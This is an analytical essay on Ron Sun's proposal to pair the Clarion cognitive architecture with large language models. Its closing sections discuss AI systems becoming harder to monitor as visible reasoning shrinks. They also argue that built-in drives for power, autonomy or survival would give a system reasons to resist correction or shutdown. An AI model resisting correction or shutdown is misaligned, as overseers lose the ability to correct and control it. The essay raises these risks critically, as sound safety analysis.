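# Ron Sun on whether cognitive architectures can fundamentally enhance large language models

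## What is Clarion, and what does Ron Sun propose to do with language models?

Ron Sun is a cognitive scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. Since the 1990s he has developed Clarion, a computer model of the human mind, and he explained the theory behind it in books published in 1994, 2002 and 2016. In three papers, dated January 2024, October 2024 and September 2025, he writes about large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Sun likens these networks to human intuition and instinct. In his view, they lack explicit thought and motives of their own, which Clarion could supply. In return, Clarion would gain the broad knowledge and command of language it has never had.

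Clarion is a cognitive architecture, a computer model of the whole human mind that combines memory, reasoning, action, learning and motivation in one framework. Its builders check it against psychological data. Most psychological models cover a single task, such as recalling a list of words, but an architecture has to handle many tasks with the same machinery. Because it runs as a program, its author also has to spell out steps that a theory in words can leave vague. Soar and ACT-R are two older, well-known examples. Sun's Clarion project has received funding from the US Office of Naval Research and the Army Research Institute. It aims both to build artificial agents for various mental tasks and to understand how people perform the same tasks, which helps explain why Sun treats a psychological theory as a source of engineering advice.

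### Two kinds of mental process

Clarion's design starts from dual-process theory, which holds that the mind uses two kinds of process. Implicit processes are largely inaccessible to consciousness. They work by association and by statistical regularities that a person absorbs from experience, as in recognising a face. Explicit processes are relatively accessible to consciousness, deliberate, and often governed by rules over symbols, as in doing long division. Many readers know the pair as System 1 and System 2 from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011).

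Kahneman's criterion, as in his title, is speed. Sun (2024) uses other criteria in *Roles of LLMs in the Overall Mental Architecture*, the October paper. Outwardly, explicit and implicit processes differ in the behaviour that experiments reveal and in how they feel to the person who has them. Inwardly, they differ in representation and processing. Explicit processes are precise and use symbols, each of which stands for something by itself, while implicit processes are approximate and use distributed representations, which are patterns across many units that mean little individually. The distinction comes from experiments on implicit learning and implicit memory, in which people pick up a regularity and perform better because of it, but can't say what it is.

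Sun (2024), in *Can A Cognitive Architecture Fundamentally Enhance LLMs?*, the January paper, defines intuition as understanding without explicit reasoning, whether it comes at once or slowly. A solution that comes to someone after a night's sleep would qualify. Wilson, Helie and Sun, in an undated set of slides titled *The Action-Centered Subsystem*, describe implicit decisions as fast and explicit rules as slower but more precise. Implicit processes thus tend to be faster than explicit ones, but speed does not define the difference. This matters for whether a language model that works on a problem at length is still relying on intuition.

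If the two kinds of process use different representations, a model of both needs two kinds of mechanism. Clarion therefore combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, which makes it a neuro-symbolic system.

### How the original Clarion works

Clarion has four subsystems. The action-centered subsystem selects actions and holds procedural knowledge, which is knowledge of how to do things. The non-action-centered subsystem holds facts and handles memory and reasoning. The motivational subsystem contains built-in drives, such as achievement, affiliation, power, autonomy and deference, and the goals that arise from them. The metacognitive subsystem monitors and regulates the other three.

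Each subsystem has an explicit top level, made of symbols and rules, and an implicit bottom level, made of neural networks. In the original Clarion, the networks were small, with three layers, and learned by backpropagation, which adjusts a network's connections to reduce its errors. Sun places intuition at the bottom level of the non-action-centered subsystem and instinct at the bottom level of the action-centered one.

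The two levels connect through concepts. Each concept has a single node at the top level and a separate node for each of its features at the bottom. In an example from Wilson and colleagues' slides, a top-level node for a particular table is linked to bottom-level nodes for "size: large", "color: white" and "number of legs: 4". Activating the table node activates its features, which the neural network can then use as input. Sun calls this top-down activation. In bottom-up activation, active features in the network partly or fully activate the concept they belong to, and the top-level rules can then apply to it.

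Sun (2025), in *Enhancing Computational Cognitive Architectures with LLMs*, explains most clearly how Clarion's parts combine in one decision. When a manager asks a new employee for opinions in a meeting, for example, the situation activates drives such as achievement, which may favour speaking up, and deference, which may favour silence. How strongly each drive is activated also depends on the employee's propensities. The metacognitive subsystem selects a goal that would satisfy the active drives, perhaps to make a good impression. The action-centered subsystem then selects an action that suits both the goal and the situation. That action may be an instruction to the non-action-centered subsystem to reason first, so reasoning in Clarion usually serves action. The system then learns from a reward, which is the degree to which the outcome satisfies the drives, so no outside trainer has to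 supply a score.

The choice of the action itself involves both levels. For a situation x, the bottom level estimates a value Q(x, a) for every available action a: the total reward the agent can expect from then on, with later rewards counting for less. It picks an action at random, with odds that favour high values:

p(a | x) = e^(Q(x, a)/α) / Σ e^(Q(x, b)/α)

The sum runs over all available actions b, and α sets how random the choice is. Meanwhile the top level looks for rules whose conditions match the situation. Clarion can settle between the levels by adding their recommendations with weights, or by a draw in which the level with the better record of success has the better chance. Once the agent has acted, received a reward r and arrived in a new situation y, the bottom level corrects its estimate by the error

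r + γ · max Q(y, b) − Q(x, a)

where γ is the discount on future reward and the maximum is over the actions b available in y. A positive error means that things went better than expected.

If the same quantity exceeds a threshold and no existing rule covers the case, the system adds a rule to the top level that specifies what to do in exactly that situation. With further experience, the system widens the rule's condition if the rule succeeds and narrows it if the rule fails. Wilson and colleagues illustrate this with a task in which a mark jumps among numbered positions. The first rule might be that 4 follows the sequence 1, 2, 3, 2, 3. If the opening 1 turns out to make no difference, the system may later drop it from the condition.

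Sun calls this bottom-up learning, the extraction of explicit rules from implicit skill. Sun, Merrill and Peterson (1998), in *A Bottom-Up Model of Skill Learning*, presented it as Clarion's departure from earlier models, most of which assumed that a learner starts with explicit instructions and turns them into skill through practice. Clarion also includes that route, called top-down learning. But people often become good at something before they can say how they do it, which models with only top-down learning have trouble explaining.

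### What the minefield experiment found

Sun says in the October paper that a mind or a machine with both levels learns faster, performs better and is better at transferring what it has learned to new conditions. He cites a 2001 article he wrote with Edward Merrill and Todd Peterson, which compared Clarion with people on a minefield navigation task. The following details come from their 1998 paper on the same task.

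Participants steered a simulated submarine through a minefield to a target before the fuel ran out. Gauges showed the fuel level and the target's direction and distance, and seven sonar readings showed how close the mines were from 45 degrees left to 45 degrees right. The layout of the mines changed at random in every episode. In the standard condition, a participant faced 60 mines, had at most 200 steps per episode, and completed 100 episodes a day for five days. Participants had too little time for careful planning because the task was meant to draw on implicit skill.

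Sun and colleagues then varied how much explicit thought could contribute. Some participants watched replays of selected episodes and said aloud what they had been thinking. An over-verbalisation group had only 25 episodes and had to do this for 15 of them. Others navigated while listening to words, about one every three seconds, and had to respond whenever a word belonged to a target category. To test transfer, two more groups practised with 30 mines, one with the distracting word task and one without it, until they succeeded 80% of the time. Both then moved to 60 mines with no distraction.

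In Clarion, the team simulated these conditions mainly by changing the threshold for learning rules. They lowered it for verbalisation and also let the model replay past episodes. They lowered it further for over-verbalisation and raised it sharply for distraction. Each comparison used ten people and ten runs of the model.

Distraction reduced success in training (p < .01) and after the move to the denser minefield (p < .05), and the size of the effect did not differ significantly between people and model in either case. Moderate verbalisation improved performance in both (p < .01), but too much sharply reduced it. The over-verbalisation group succeeded in 10% of episodes, or about 3% when one exceptional participant was excluded, compared with 33% for ordinary verbalisation. In three of the conditions, the correlations between the learning curves of people and model ranged from .82 to .91.

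These results fit Sun's claim, but they support it only indirectly, as Sun and colleagues acknowledged. Nobody can switch off one level of a person's mind, so they inferred the contribution of explicit thought from what happened when they encouraged it or interfered with it. A program does allow the direct test, but the 1998 paper doesn't compare the full model with a one-level version. Sun and colleagues also chose the threshold for each condition in line with their theory, which makes a good match less surprising. Samples of ten each are also small for concluding that people and the model respond alike. The over-verbalisation result is perhaps the most instructive, because it suggests that adding explicit thought helps only up to a point, and a combined system would have to get the amount right.

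One task cannot validate a model of the whole mind, so Sun's broader case rests on the range of findings that Clarion has reproduced since then, from creative problem solving to moral judgment and the effects of motivation on performance. In the 2025 paper he writes that Clarion accounts for a wider range of psychological data than any other existing architecture. Zhang (2026) disagrees in *Cognitive algorithms and systems of episodic memory, semantic memory and their learnings*, a review posted in February 2026, writing that in practice Clarion has not simulated as many human behaviours and processes as ACT-R. Zhang does count bottom-up learning as a real advantage over ACT-R. But the review describes Clarion from publications no later than 2004, so the comparison may well leave out the later work on motivation and problem solving. Neither author offers a count, so Sun's claim remains an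 assertion by Clarion's own creator.

### The proposal

The full title of Sun's January 2024 paper is *Can A Cognitive Architecture Fundamentally Enhance LLMs? Or Vice Versa?* Sun uses "fundamentally" to mean a change of structure. Adding well-established elements of human psychology that he thinks language models lack, such as explicit processes and intrinsic motivation, would count. The term does not cover adding parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), changing how the model is pretrained on text, or fine-tuning it (training it further for particular uses).

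This defines the kind of change but not its size. A model could acquire an entirely new structure without working any better, or improve enormously through more training alone. Sun also expects the change to make systems more capable, more reliable and more human-like, but that is a separate claim and needs its own evidence.

"Vice versa" refers to the possibility that language models could enhance cognitive architectures. Some of these architectures date from the 1970s and still show their age, and Sun concedes that they have been useful for little beyond simulating small laboratory experiments. Language models could help them deal with the complexity of the real world.

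In October 2024 he set the argument out as four propositions:

1. Language models may correspond to human intuition, instinct and other implicit processes.
2. Capturing the whole human mind also takes explicit, symbolic processes.
3. Cognitive architectures with both kinds of process can fundamentally enhance language models, because they offer a framework in which the two work together.
4. Language models can in turn improve cognitive architectures, and so yield better models of the human mind.

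That paper also gave the combination a name, Clarion_L, for a Clarion with language models at its bottom level.

In the September 2025 paper, Sun starts from the fourth proposition. He says that Clarion's small networks hold too little implicit knowledge, that it cannot communicate in natural language, and that its two levels interact in too few ways. The earlier papers had left open how the levels should communicate once a language model occupies the lower one, and Sun now chooses ordinary language. He works through examples, including a request to fetch a knife in an unfamiliar house, and partially specifies the whole system, but he reports no test results. He is also more guarded than in 2024 about the benefits to AI, saying that the combination "may, in some way" help to make AI systems more capable and more human-like. His firmer claims concern what language models can do for Clarion.

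## Why does Sun compare language models to human intuition?

Sun's plan depends on his first proposition, that language models may correspond to implicit processes. A language model could not fill the bottom level of Clarion if it did less than implicit processes do, and it might not need the top level if it did more. He supports the proposition with an account of how intuition could arise from text and experiments in which language models answered much as people do.

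### From repeated experience to intuition

In the January paper, Sun argues that language preserves much of the implicit knowledge that people gain from repeated experience. A single sentence may fail to convey an intuition, and the process behind it may be impossible to put into words, but a vast number of sentences by many people can together convey a fair amount. Those sentences also contain the common sense that intuition draws on, such as how objects fall and how people take offence.

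Training a language model does roughly what experience does for a person. The network learns statistical patterns from an enormous number of text examples and generalises to cases those examples don't include. Sun concludes that a model can acquire something comparable to a wide range of human intuition.

Sun also sees a similarity in how intuitions and language models' outputs form. When people have an intuition, they usually think of the most likely possibility without reviewing the others, and they may put it into words as they go, without planning the sentence. Language models also produce text piece by piece. Sun suggests that in both cases there are too many possible inferences and wordings to examine one by one.

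The October paper gives matching lists of traits for human intuition and language models. According to Sun, both are associative, exploit statistical patterns, work by similarity and are not conscious. Both also run without step-by-step control, often fail to follow rules rigorously, and develop through large amounts of repeated experience. He cites psychological research for the human traits and calls the models' traits self-evident.

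Some of these matches are loose. In people, "not conscious" distinguishes some processes from others that the same person is conscious of, but the phrase also describes a pocket calculator, which has no conscious processes. Most of the other traits fit neural networks in general, including the small ones in the original Clarion, as Sun was already arguing in the 1990s. The lists therefore support putting some kind of neural network at the bottom level, and the reason to choose a language model in particular is how much it has learned.

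Sun extends the argument to instinct largely by analogy. He quotes a dictionary that defines instinct as an innate, typically fixed pattern of behaviour in animals, and he strikes out "innate" and "in animals". The revised definition covers both jumping away from a snake and motor skills acquired by practice. He needs the change because a network that learns from text has no evolutionary inheritance, but the change makes instinct hard to tell apart from habit. As evidence, he cites Chen and colleagues (2021), who showed that Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can learn to act in a reinforcement-learning setting. This does not show that a model trained on text has instincts. Sun's own theory also makes instinct depend on felt needs, which he thinks language models lack. His case for instinct is therefore considerably weaker than his case for intuition.

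### What the experiments found

In the 2025 paper, Sun calls the experimental results "preliminary indications" that language models capture intuition. The main studies he cites date from 2022 and 2023, and the models in them were far behind the leading systems by late 2026.

In *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022) gave people and GPT-3 a false-belief task, a standard test of reasoning about what someone else believes. In one passage, Sean puts a book in a box and leaves the room, Anna moves it to a basket, and the question is where Sean thinks the book is. In half of the 192 passages, the first character sees the move. GPT-3 assigned the correct location a higher probability than the other location 74.5% of the time, while people answered correctly 82.7% of the time.

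Sun takes this to show that people and language models are similarly imperfect at attributing beliefs. Trott and colleagues concluded instead that people rely on something besides exposure to language, because what the character knew influenced people's answers more than GPT-3's probabilities could explain. The size of the gap between people and GPT-3 is uncertain, though, because they excluded almost half of their 1,156 participants, mostly for failing attention checks. Among everyone who named one of the two locations, people were 73.1% accurate, slightly below GPT-3.

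Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, repeated the test on 41 models with downloadable weights. Only 14 responded reliably to what the character knew, and the best again reached 74.5%. These were mostly small, older models, so the scores are weak evidence about the best systems of 2026. The more useful finding is that both people and models were more likely to infer a false belief from "John thinks the book is in the" than from "John looks for the book in the". The effect in people was well within the range found in the models, so the statistics of language could explain it, though they could not explain people's stronger response to what John had seen. The wording effect is perhaps the best evidence for Sun's idea, because it involves a subtle expectation that people and networks could both absorb from language.

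Other evidence comes from tests of logical reasoning. People judge an argument more accurately when its content agrees with what they believe, which psychologists call a content effect. Suppose that all students read and that some people who read also write essays. Many people accept that some students therefore write essays, although this does not follow. Far fewer accept an argument of the same form that concludes that some students are professors. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, found the same bias in several language models, which also tended to be less confident on problems that took people longer. However, the models generally did better than people on the Wason selection task, which asks which cards someone must turn over to check a rule, and they made somewhat different mistakes.

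Stronger models have since moved away from the human pattern. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms, arguments with two premises and a conclusion. On average, the models were 10.8 percentage points more accurate when a syllogism's validity matched the believability of its conclusion than when the two conflicted. The difference was below two points in the four most accurate models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, which judged 99.6% of the syllogisms correctly. Sun could answer, as he does about reasoning models, that a trained logician's intuition is logical too. But if biased and unbiased answers both count as signs of intuition, content effects aren't evidence for it.

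Sun also cites findings that language models' similarity judgments correlate with people's at 0.4 to 0.8 for visual scenes and 0.6 to 0.9 for colours. The scenes come from *Predicting Human Similarity Judgments Using Large Language Models* (Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2022), which actually used photographs of animals, fruit, furniture and other objects. People wrote descriptions of the photographs, and BERT, an early language model, converted these into lists of numbers. The team then reweighted the numbers to fit human ratings of similarity. On photographs left out of the fitting, this method explained between 23% and 62% of the variation in the ratings, depending on the category, which corresponds to correlations of about 0.5 to 0.8. Because people looked at the photographs and described them, the result mainly shows how much visual information a description retains.

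In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) gave GPT models three human ratings as examples, then asked them how similar two colours were. Every model's ratings had a correlation above 0.6 with people's, and GPT-4's correlation was 0.89. The highest correlations for taste and timbre were lower, at 0.54 and 0.42. GPT-4 had learned from images as well as text, although Sun describes the colour result as coming from a text-only model. Marjieh and colleagues doubt that the images mattered, because GPT-4 improved on its predecessors about as much for pitch as for colour. The models also received each colour as a hex code, which specifies its amounts of red, green and blue, so they could have estimated some of the similarity by comparing numbers.

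None of these experiments isolates human intuition. In Lampinen and colleagues' card task, for instance, participants who took longer were more accurate, which suggests that deliberation contributed to the human results. A model that matches those results is matching a mixture of intuition and deliberation.

### Could a system behave intuitively without intuition?

Even if the match were perfect, someone could object that a system can act as if it had intuition without having any. Sun responds with the Chinese room, a thought experiment the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. Someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. The answers look competent, but the person understands none of them, and Searle argues that a computer running a program doesn't understand its answers either.

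Sun replies that no such room could work in practice. The task is too complex and the person too slow, so the room would fail any objective test. He concludes that a system can't exhibit understanding in its behaviour without having it. The same probably holds for intuition, if the behaviour covers a reasonably broad range. Searle also considered a room full of people who each act as one node of a neural network. Sun answers that this might take billions of people, and that if they passed the test, they would understand collectively.

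This doesn't refute Searle. He asks what would follow if the room did give the right answers, and the slowness of a person with a rulebook has no bearing on that. Sun himself attributes the room's failure to slowness and complexity, so that failure can't show that success requires understanding. He also asserts, without argument, what Searle denies about the crowd. He is left with an empirical bet that, in practice, only systems with intuition will show the full range of intuitive behaviour.

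Sun gives an example that challenges this bet. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus predicted that computers would never beat the best human chess players because they lacked intuition, and IBM's Deep Blue proved him wrong. Sun comments that raw computing power may substitute for intuition. If so, a machine without intuition produced behaviour that requires intuition in people, and the bet holds only because of its condition about a broad range.

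Researchers can at least test for breadth. In 2022, Trott and colleagues proposed crediting language models with the ability to represent beliefs if they succeed in a wide range of experiments, as long as people would get the same credit for the same success. Early models did poorly by this standard. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 could handle this, but when Ullman (2023) varied the test, for example by making the bag transparent, it often failed to recognise that the person no longer had a false belief. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) found reasoning models consistently more robust to such changes. They attribute this to the models finding the correct solution more reliably, and doubt that the models reason about minds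 in a fundamentally new way. The bet looks better than it did in 2023, but the improvement came from models trained to work through problems at length, which most people would not call intuition.

### Can text connect a model to the world?

Another objection concerns grounding, the connection between a representation and what it represents. Sun names Bender and Koller (2020) and Titus (2024) among those who hold that meaning cannot come from statistical associations among words alone. On their view, a model could learn that "knife" often occurs near "kitchen" without the word referring to any knife.

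Sun follows the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, who argued in 2023 that reference is the essential form of grounding and that a language model can have it indirectly. People handle knives and write about them, and the model learns from their texts, so its representations are causally connected to actual knives. A representation must also be capable of being right or wrong, and the model's history of learning provides the standard for judging which it is. Predicting the next piece of text is the model's "proximate" function, through which it can acquire the "ultimate" function of representing the world. Sun considers images and physical interaction informative but unnecessary for reference.

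Experiments on similarity can't settle this dispute because, as Sun points out, even sceptics accept that word statistics correlate strongly with relationships in the world. The disagreement is over whether such a correlation, with the right history, amounts to reference. Reference wouldn't establish intuition either, because explicit thoughts also refer to things. If Mollo and Millière are right, they have removed an obstacle to Sun's claim but not directly supported it.

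Sun also says that learning about the world through text is apparently close enough to learning through the senses. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) found that larger GPT models came close to human ratings of how strongly words relate to each of the senses, but every model still differed from people significantly more than people differed from one another. Sun thinks gaps between models and people probably reflect a lack of explicit thought, but for a task about sights, sounds and smells, missing senses seem at least as likely an explanation.

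### Does similar behaviour imply a similar mechanism?

Shared traits and similar answers support the view that a language model can do some of what intuition does in people, but they do not show that it works in the same way. Trott and colleagues noted in 2022 that several routes may lead to the same behaviour, and that models could learn from text to imitate what people do through innate abilities. They also estimated that GPT-3 had processed over 200 billion words, roughly 2,000 times as many as a ten-year-old child has encountered. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) describes the behavioural evidence for content effects as robust but the mechanisms as poorly understood.

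An engineer who wants a component with broad, quick and fallible judgment only needs a language model to do what human intuition does. But Sun also expects language models to make Clarion a better model of the human mind, and for that they would have to work in a similar way to human intuition, at least at some level of description.

The comparison also assumes that the mind has two kinds of process. Single-process accounts in psychology instead explain intuition and deliberation with the same kind of process. In *A Call for Unification of Dual- and Single-Process Accounts in Cognitive Models*, Larue and Juvina (2016) examined this disagreement by comparing ACT-R with Clarion, and proposed a model within ACT-R that would unify the two accounts.

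Lampinen and colleagues use the study that Sun cites to raise a related challenge. Belief bias and the card task were among the main reasons psychologists proposed two systems. Yet a single network produced both biased and logical answers, and given a few examples, one model went from heavily biased to almost perfect on the simplest task. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the network may have learned when to favour logic over expectation, in which case adding a second system might be unnecessary. They are more cautious about people, because neuroscientists generally locate such control outside the brain's language areas.

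Sun responds to the single-system view by arguing that symbolic processes should stay separate even if a language model could eventually perform them all, partly because people could then inspect and control them more easily. This is a reason to build a system in two parts whether or not the mind has two parts. But his account of what language models lack depends on the mind having two parts. If one kind of process produces both intuition and deliberate thought, a language model does not correspond to half of the mind, and Sun cannot infer what it lacks from what the other half does.

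## What does Sun think language models lack, and do reasoning models change that?

Sun draws his list of what language models lack partly from psychology and partly from tests of the models. In his 2024 papers, he says they follow rules unreliably, plan poorly, have little memory for past episodes or the current task, cannot properly monitor their own thinking or keep learning as they go, and have no motives of their own.

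On rule-following, Sun cites a 2021 study by Betz and colleagues, in which models that had to choose among possible inferences often picked the one that shared the most words with the question. On planning, he cites Bubeck and colleagues, who examined GPT-4 in 2023 and found that it lacked planning, working memory and the ability to backtrack, or return to an earlier step and try something else. Sun uses "continuous learning" to mean learning from situations as they arise, without waiting for another round of training.

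AI systems have since narrowed some of these gaps. The clearest progress is in rigorous reasoning, where models proved long-standing conjectures in 2026. The proofs also suggest better planning, because solving an open problem requires choosing an approach and abandoning those that fail. There are signs of better self-monitoring as well. According to a post in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive*, the OpenAI model that reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad seemed to check its own work much more precisely than earlier models.

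Developers can provide episodic memory by keeping a record outside the model. Sun pointed to a 2023 system by Park and colleagues that stored an agent's experiences as text and retrieved them to plan its actions. Such a record gives a model access to past experiences but leaves its network unchanged, so it falls short of the continuous learning Sun has in mind. The mathematical results don't show that kind of learning either, because a model can solve an isolated problem and retain nothing from it.

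### From an open question to trained intuition

In January 2024, Sun granted that language models have some symbolic ability, since they handle grammatical structure and combine familiar parts into new wholes. But human intuition has some too. For example, people produce grammatical sentences without working through the rules. Because the models' abilities were limited in much the same way, he saw no need to credit them with anything beyond implicit processes.

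In October Sun asked whether they might eventually do more. He answered no for the present but "maybe" for the future, because larger models were making fewer errors and enough quantity might make up for a lack of quality. He called this an open question and cited Dreyfus's failed prediction about chess as a warning.

In the same paper, Sun wrote that educated people can eliminate the content effects they share with language models, "e.g., in mathematical theorem proving". Theorem proving is a useful standard because it was his own example of the rigour that people can achieve and language models could not.

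Developers later introduced reasoning models, which they train largely by reinforcement learning. In September 2025, Sun considered the objection that OpenAI's o4 and DeepSeek's R1 were so good at complex mathematics that they must go beyond intuition. He replied that people can also train their intuition to reason well. A logician may reason correctly without consciously going through the steps, and a chess master may see a good move before analysing the alternatives. He concluded that good reasoning alone does not indicate anything more than intuition.

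That is true of any single answer, which could come from careful deduction, memory or a hunch. But in 2024 Sun used the models' poor reasoning to argue that they had only implicit processes, and in 2025 he held that good reasoning was compatible with this too. If the claim fits both poor and good reasoning, neither is evidence for it.

The reply is also hard to reconcile with Sun's answer to Searle, in which he infers intuition from a reasonably broad range of intuitive behaviour. By the same principle, a broad range of rigorous reasoning should be evidence of explicit thought. Sun could say that trained intuition might explain the reasoning instead. But Deep Blue showed that raw computing power can also produce behaviour that looks intuitive, and Sun still infers intuition in language models from their behaviour.

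Sun's human experts are also a poor comparison for reasoning models. A logician usually acquires that intuition through years of deliberate practice with explicit rules, which Clarion would treat as top-down learning. A mathematician who intuitively sees an implication still has to prove it explicitly. These experts can also skip intermediate steps, whereas reasoning models typically write out many of them.

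### Do written steps count as explicit thought?

If performance can't show whether Sun is right, his claim has to rest on how a language model represents and processes knowledge. His theory does separate implicit from explicit knowledge on this basis. Whatever a language model writes, its network uses distributed representations, so by this criterion everything inside it is implicit. Good performance then can't refute the claim, but the claim only describes how the models are built and no longer gives a reason to expect them to fail at proofs.

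In January 2024, Sun discussed chain-of-thought prompts, which get a model to write out intermediate steps. He described them as an explicit process guiding an implicit one. At that time the guidance came from whoever wrote the prompt, but a reasoning model produces the steps without being told to.

Those steps also look fairly explicit by Sun's later account. In the September 2025 paper, Sun treats language as a symbolic representation, stores explicit knowledge as text and gives Clarion a working memory that holds text. He compares the exchange between the two levels to inner dialogue, following the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that thought develops as people turn conversation with others into conversation with themselves. A model does something similar when it writes a step, reads it back and builds on it, using its own text as working memory.

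However, nothing in a language model guarantees that each step follows from the last. Clarion's top level would apply a rule or run a theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions by fixed logical rules. A language model generates every step with the same network that generates its quick guesses, and its written reasoning may omit part of what led to the answer. A reasoning model therefore seems to use explicit representations produced by an implicit process. Sun's theory pairs explicit representations with explicit processing, so reasoning models don't fit neatly into either its explicit or its implicit category.

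A model's visible reasoning may also become a less useful guide, because frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without it, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026).

### Who supplied the rigour in the proofs of 2026?

Mathematics is a good test of Sun's position because he had used theorem proving as an example and because one false step can ruin a proof. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how often points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Outside mathematicians checked the proof. OpenAI's *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture* describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning model, with no specific training for mathematics and no added machinery for searching through proof strategies.

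Later results also came with a computer check. On October 18, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about how sharply waves can focus. A version followed the next day in Lean, a language for writing proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step against fixed rules. OpenAI announced the result on October 26 in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Such checking is explicit, symbolic processing in exactly the sense Sun intends, so it matters whether the language model supplied the rigour or needed Lean for it.

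The order of work suggests that the model supplied the central idea. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes the process for ten other results. An internal version of the company's Astra model found the arguments, people and the model turned them into manuscripts, and the model translated each argument into Lean only after that. Lean can expose a gap in a proof and fill in some routine steps, but it can't supply the central idea. The translation is also demanding, because the model has to state everything in a form that Lean can check by fixed rules.

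A much larger release on October 6, presented in OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, gives some idea of how reliable the models are without a complete formal check. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 372 results from about 4,000 problems that OpenAI had given the model. Only 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. That failure rate is low, but four days is very little time for mathematicians to read hundreds of papers.

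These results also look less like brute force than Deep Blue's chess did. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. Only 78 of the 372 were counterexamples, the kind of result that a wide search seems most likely to find. But training the model took far more computing, so this doesn't rule out Sun's idea that quantity can make up for quality, and he seems right to have left the question open.

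Still, a language model paired with a proof checker resembles the hybrid that Sun recommends. In his design, the top level verifies and corrects what the language model proposes, and he allows a theorem prover there. The withdrawn proofs show why this is useful. But Lean checks only what someone has formalized in it. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted one counterexample to the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which is enough to disprove it. The accompanying papers also state that infinitely many counterexamples exist, and for that claim a reader has to rely on the model's own rigour or on human checking.

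This would be a very limited version of Clarion, though, because a checker like Lean doesn't set goals, choose an approach or extract rules from the language model. Mathematicians use Lean too, and nobody infers from this that they lack explicit thought. A better example of Sun's hybrid is AlphaGeometry, the 2024 system by Trinh and colleagues that he cites as evidence for combining the two methods. Its language model suggested additions to a geometric diagram and a symbolic program worked out the consequences, so both helped find the proof.

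For local smoothing, the dates show that the Lean version came after the proof, but not what other software the model used while searching for it. If the model ran calculations or small formal checks, symbolic processing also contributed to the discovery. Such help is not always necessary. According to the Lean community post, the 2025 Olympiad model worked without tools, code, internet access or Lean.

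It is likely that the language models did most of the mathematical reasoning and that Lean gave people good reason to trust it. Sun's 2024 view that language models lacked rigorous reasoning is therefore out of date, at least for mathematics. His advice to pair them with symbolic processes has held up better.

### Should symbolic processes stay outside the model?

Sun's fallback argument, from October 2024, is that symbolic processes should stay separate even if language models could master them. Sun wants people to be able to inspect and control a system, trace how it reached a result, and get an explanation from it. The system would also be able to monitor its thinking, change its reasoning or behaviour without extensive retraining, and learn something from a single case.

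There is a strong case that explicit rules make a system easier to control, but only to the extent that the rules determine what it does. A person can read a rule, change it and know what the new rule says, whereas retraining a network may have side effects that are hard to predict. But if a language model makes most of the decisions, a readable set of rules beside it may give a false impression of transparency.

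Symbols let people verify a result, but explaining it is harder because an explanation also has to pick out what matters. A Lean proof is about as explicit as reasoning can be, since a computer can trace every step, but that doesn't make it enlightening. The computer scientist Henry Yuen complained that OpenAI's paper on quantum parallel repetition, one of the ten results, explained routine preliminaries at length and then introduced the crucial idea without comment. He adds in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that the Lean proof "doesn't give me any understanding". OpenAI seems to accept the general point, since it calls its October 26 manuscripts a form of "raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them.

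The benefits to the system are less clearly tied to a separate symbolic part. The Olympiad model apparently checked its own work without one. Sun says that "prompt engineering" doesn't count as learning from a single case, so following a new instruction in a prompt is not enough. Yet in the 2025 specification, Sun lists learning through prompts as one way Clarion's bottom level can absorb explicit knowledge. If this counts as learning in Clarion, it is hard to see why it shouldn't count in a language model outside Clarion.

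Unlike Sun's original argument, the fallback doesn't depend on language models being bad at reasoning, so improvements in their reasoning can't refute it. But it also requires much less than Clarion, because readable rules or a proof checker used alongside a language model could provide the control.

### Would human-like drives make AI safer?

Sun also thinks language models lack motives, which better reasoning does not obviously supply. In January 2024, he argued that a system without goals will act haphazardly or depend on fixed reflexes, which work only in fairly simple circumstances. External rewards could teach it what to do, but it is unclear who would provide them in the natural world. He therefore wants to give language models Clarion's drives. He expects this to improve their autonomy, consistency and alignment with human values, and to help people and machines understand one another.

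Sun supports the claim about values mainly by arguing that Clarion's drives help explain human behaviour, including moral judgment. But those drives have to explain bad behaviour as well as good. Rivals for the same job may understand each other perfectly and still be in conflict, because their drives are identical. Alignment usually means that an AI system acts on what people want, not that it wants the same things for itself.

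The list of drives includes power and autonomy, which makes this worry concrete. A system that is satisfied by having power over others or acting independently has a reason to resist correction. Sun also describes staying alive as the main need of any organism. He doesn't propose that need specifically for AI, but a system that had it would have a reason to avoid being switched off. And because Clarion learns from the satisfaction of its own drives, people would lose one of the places where they can now correct what a system learns.

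Sun could answer that the list also includes affiliation and deference, and that the strength of each drive can vary, as it does between people. A designer could make deference strong and the desire for power weak. The drives alone would then not provide alignment, because it would also depend on getting their strengths right and keeping them right as the system learns.

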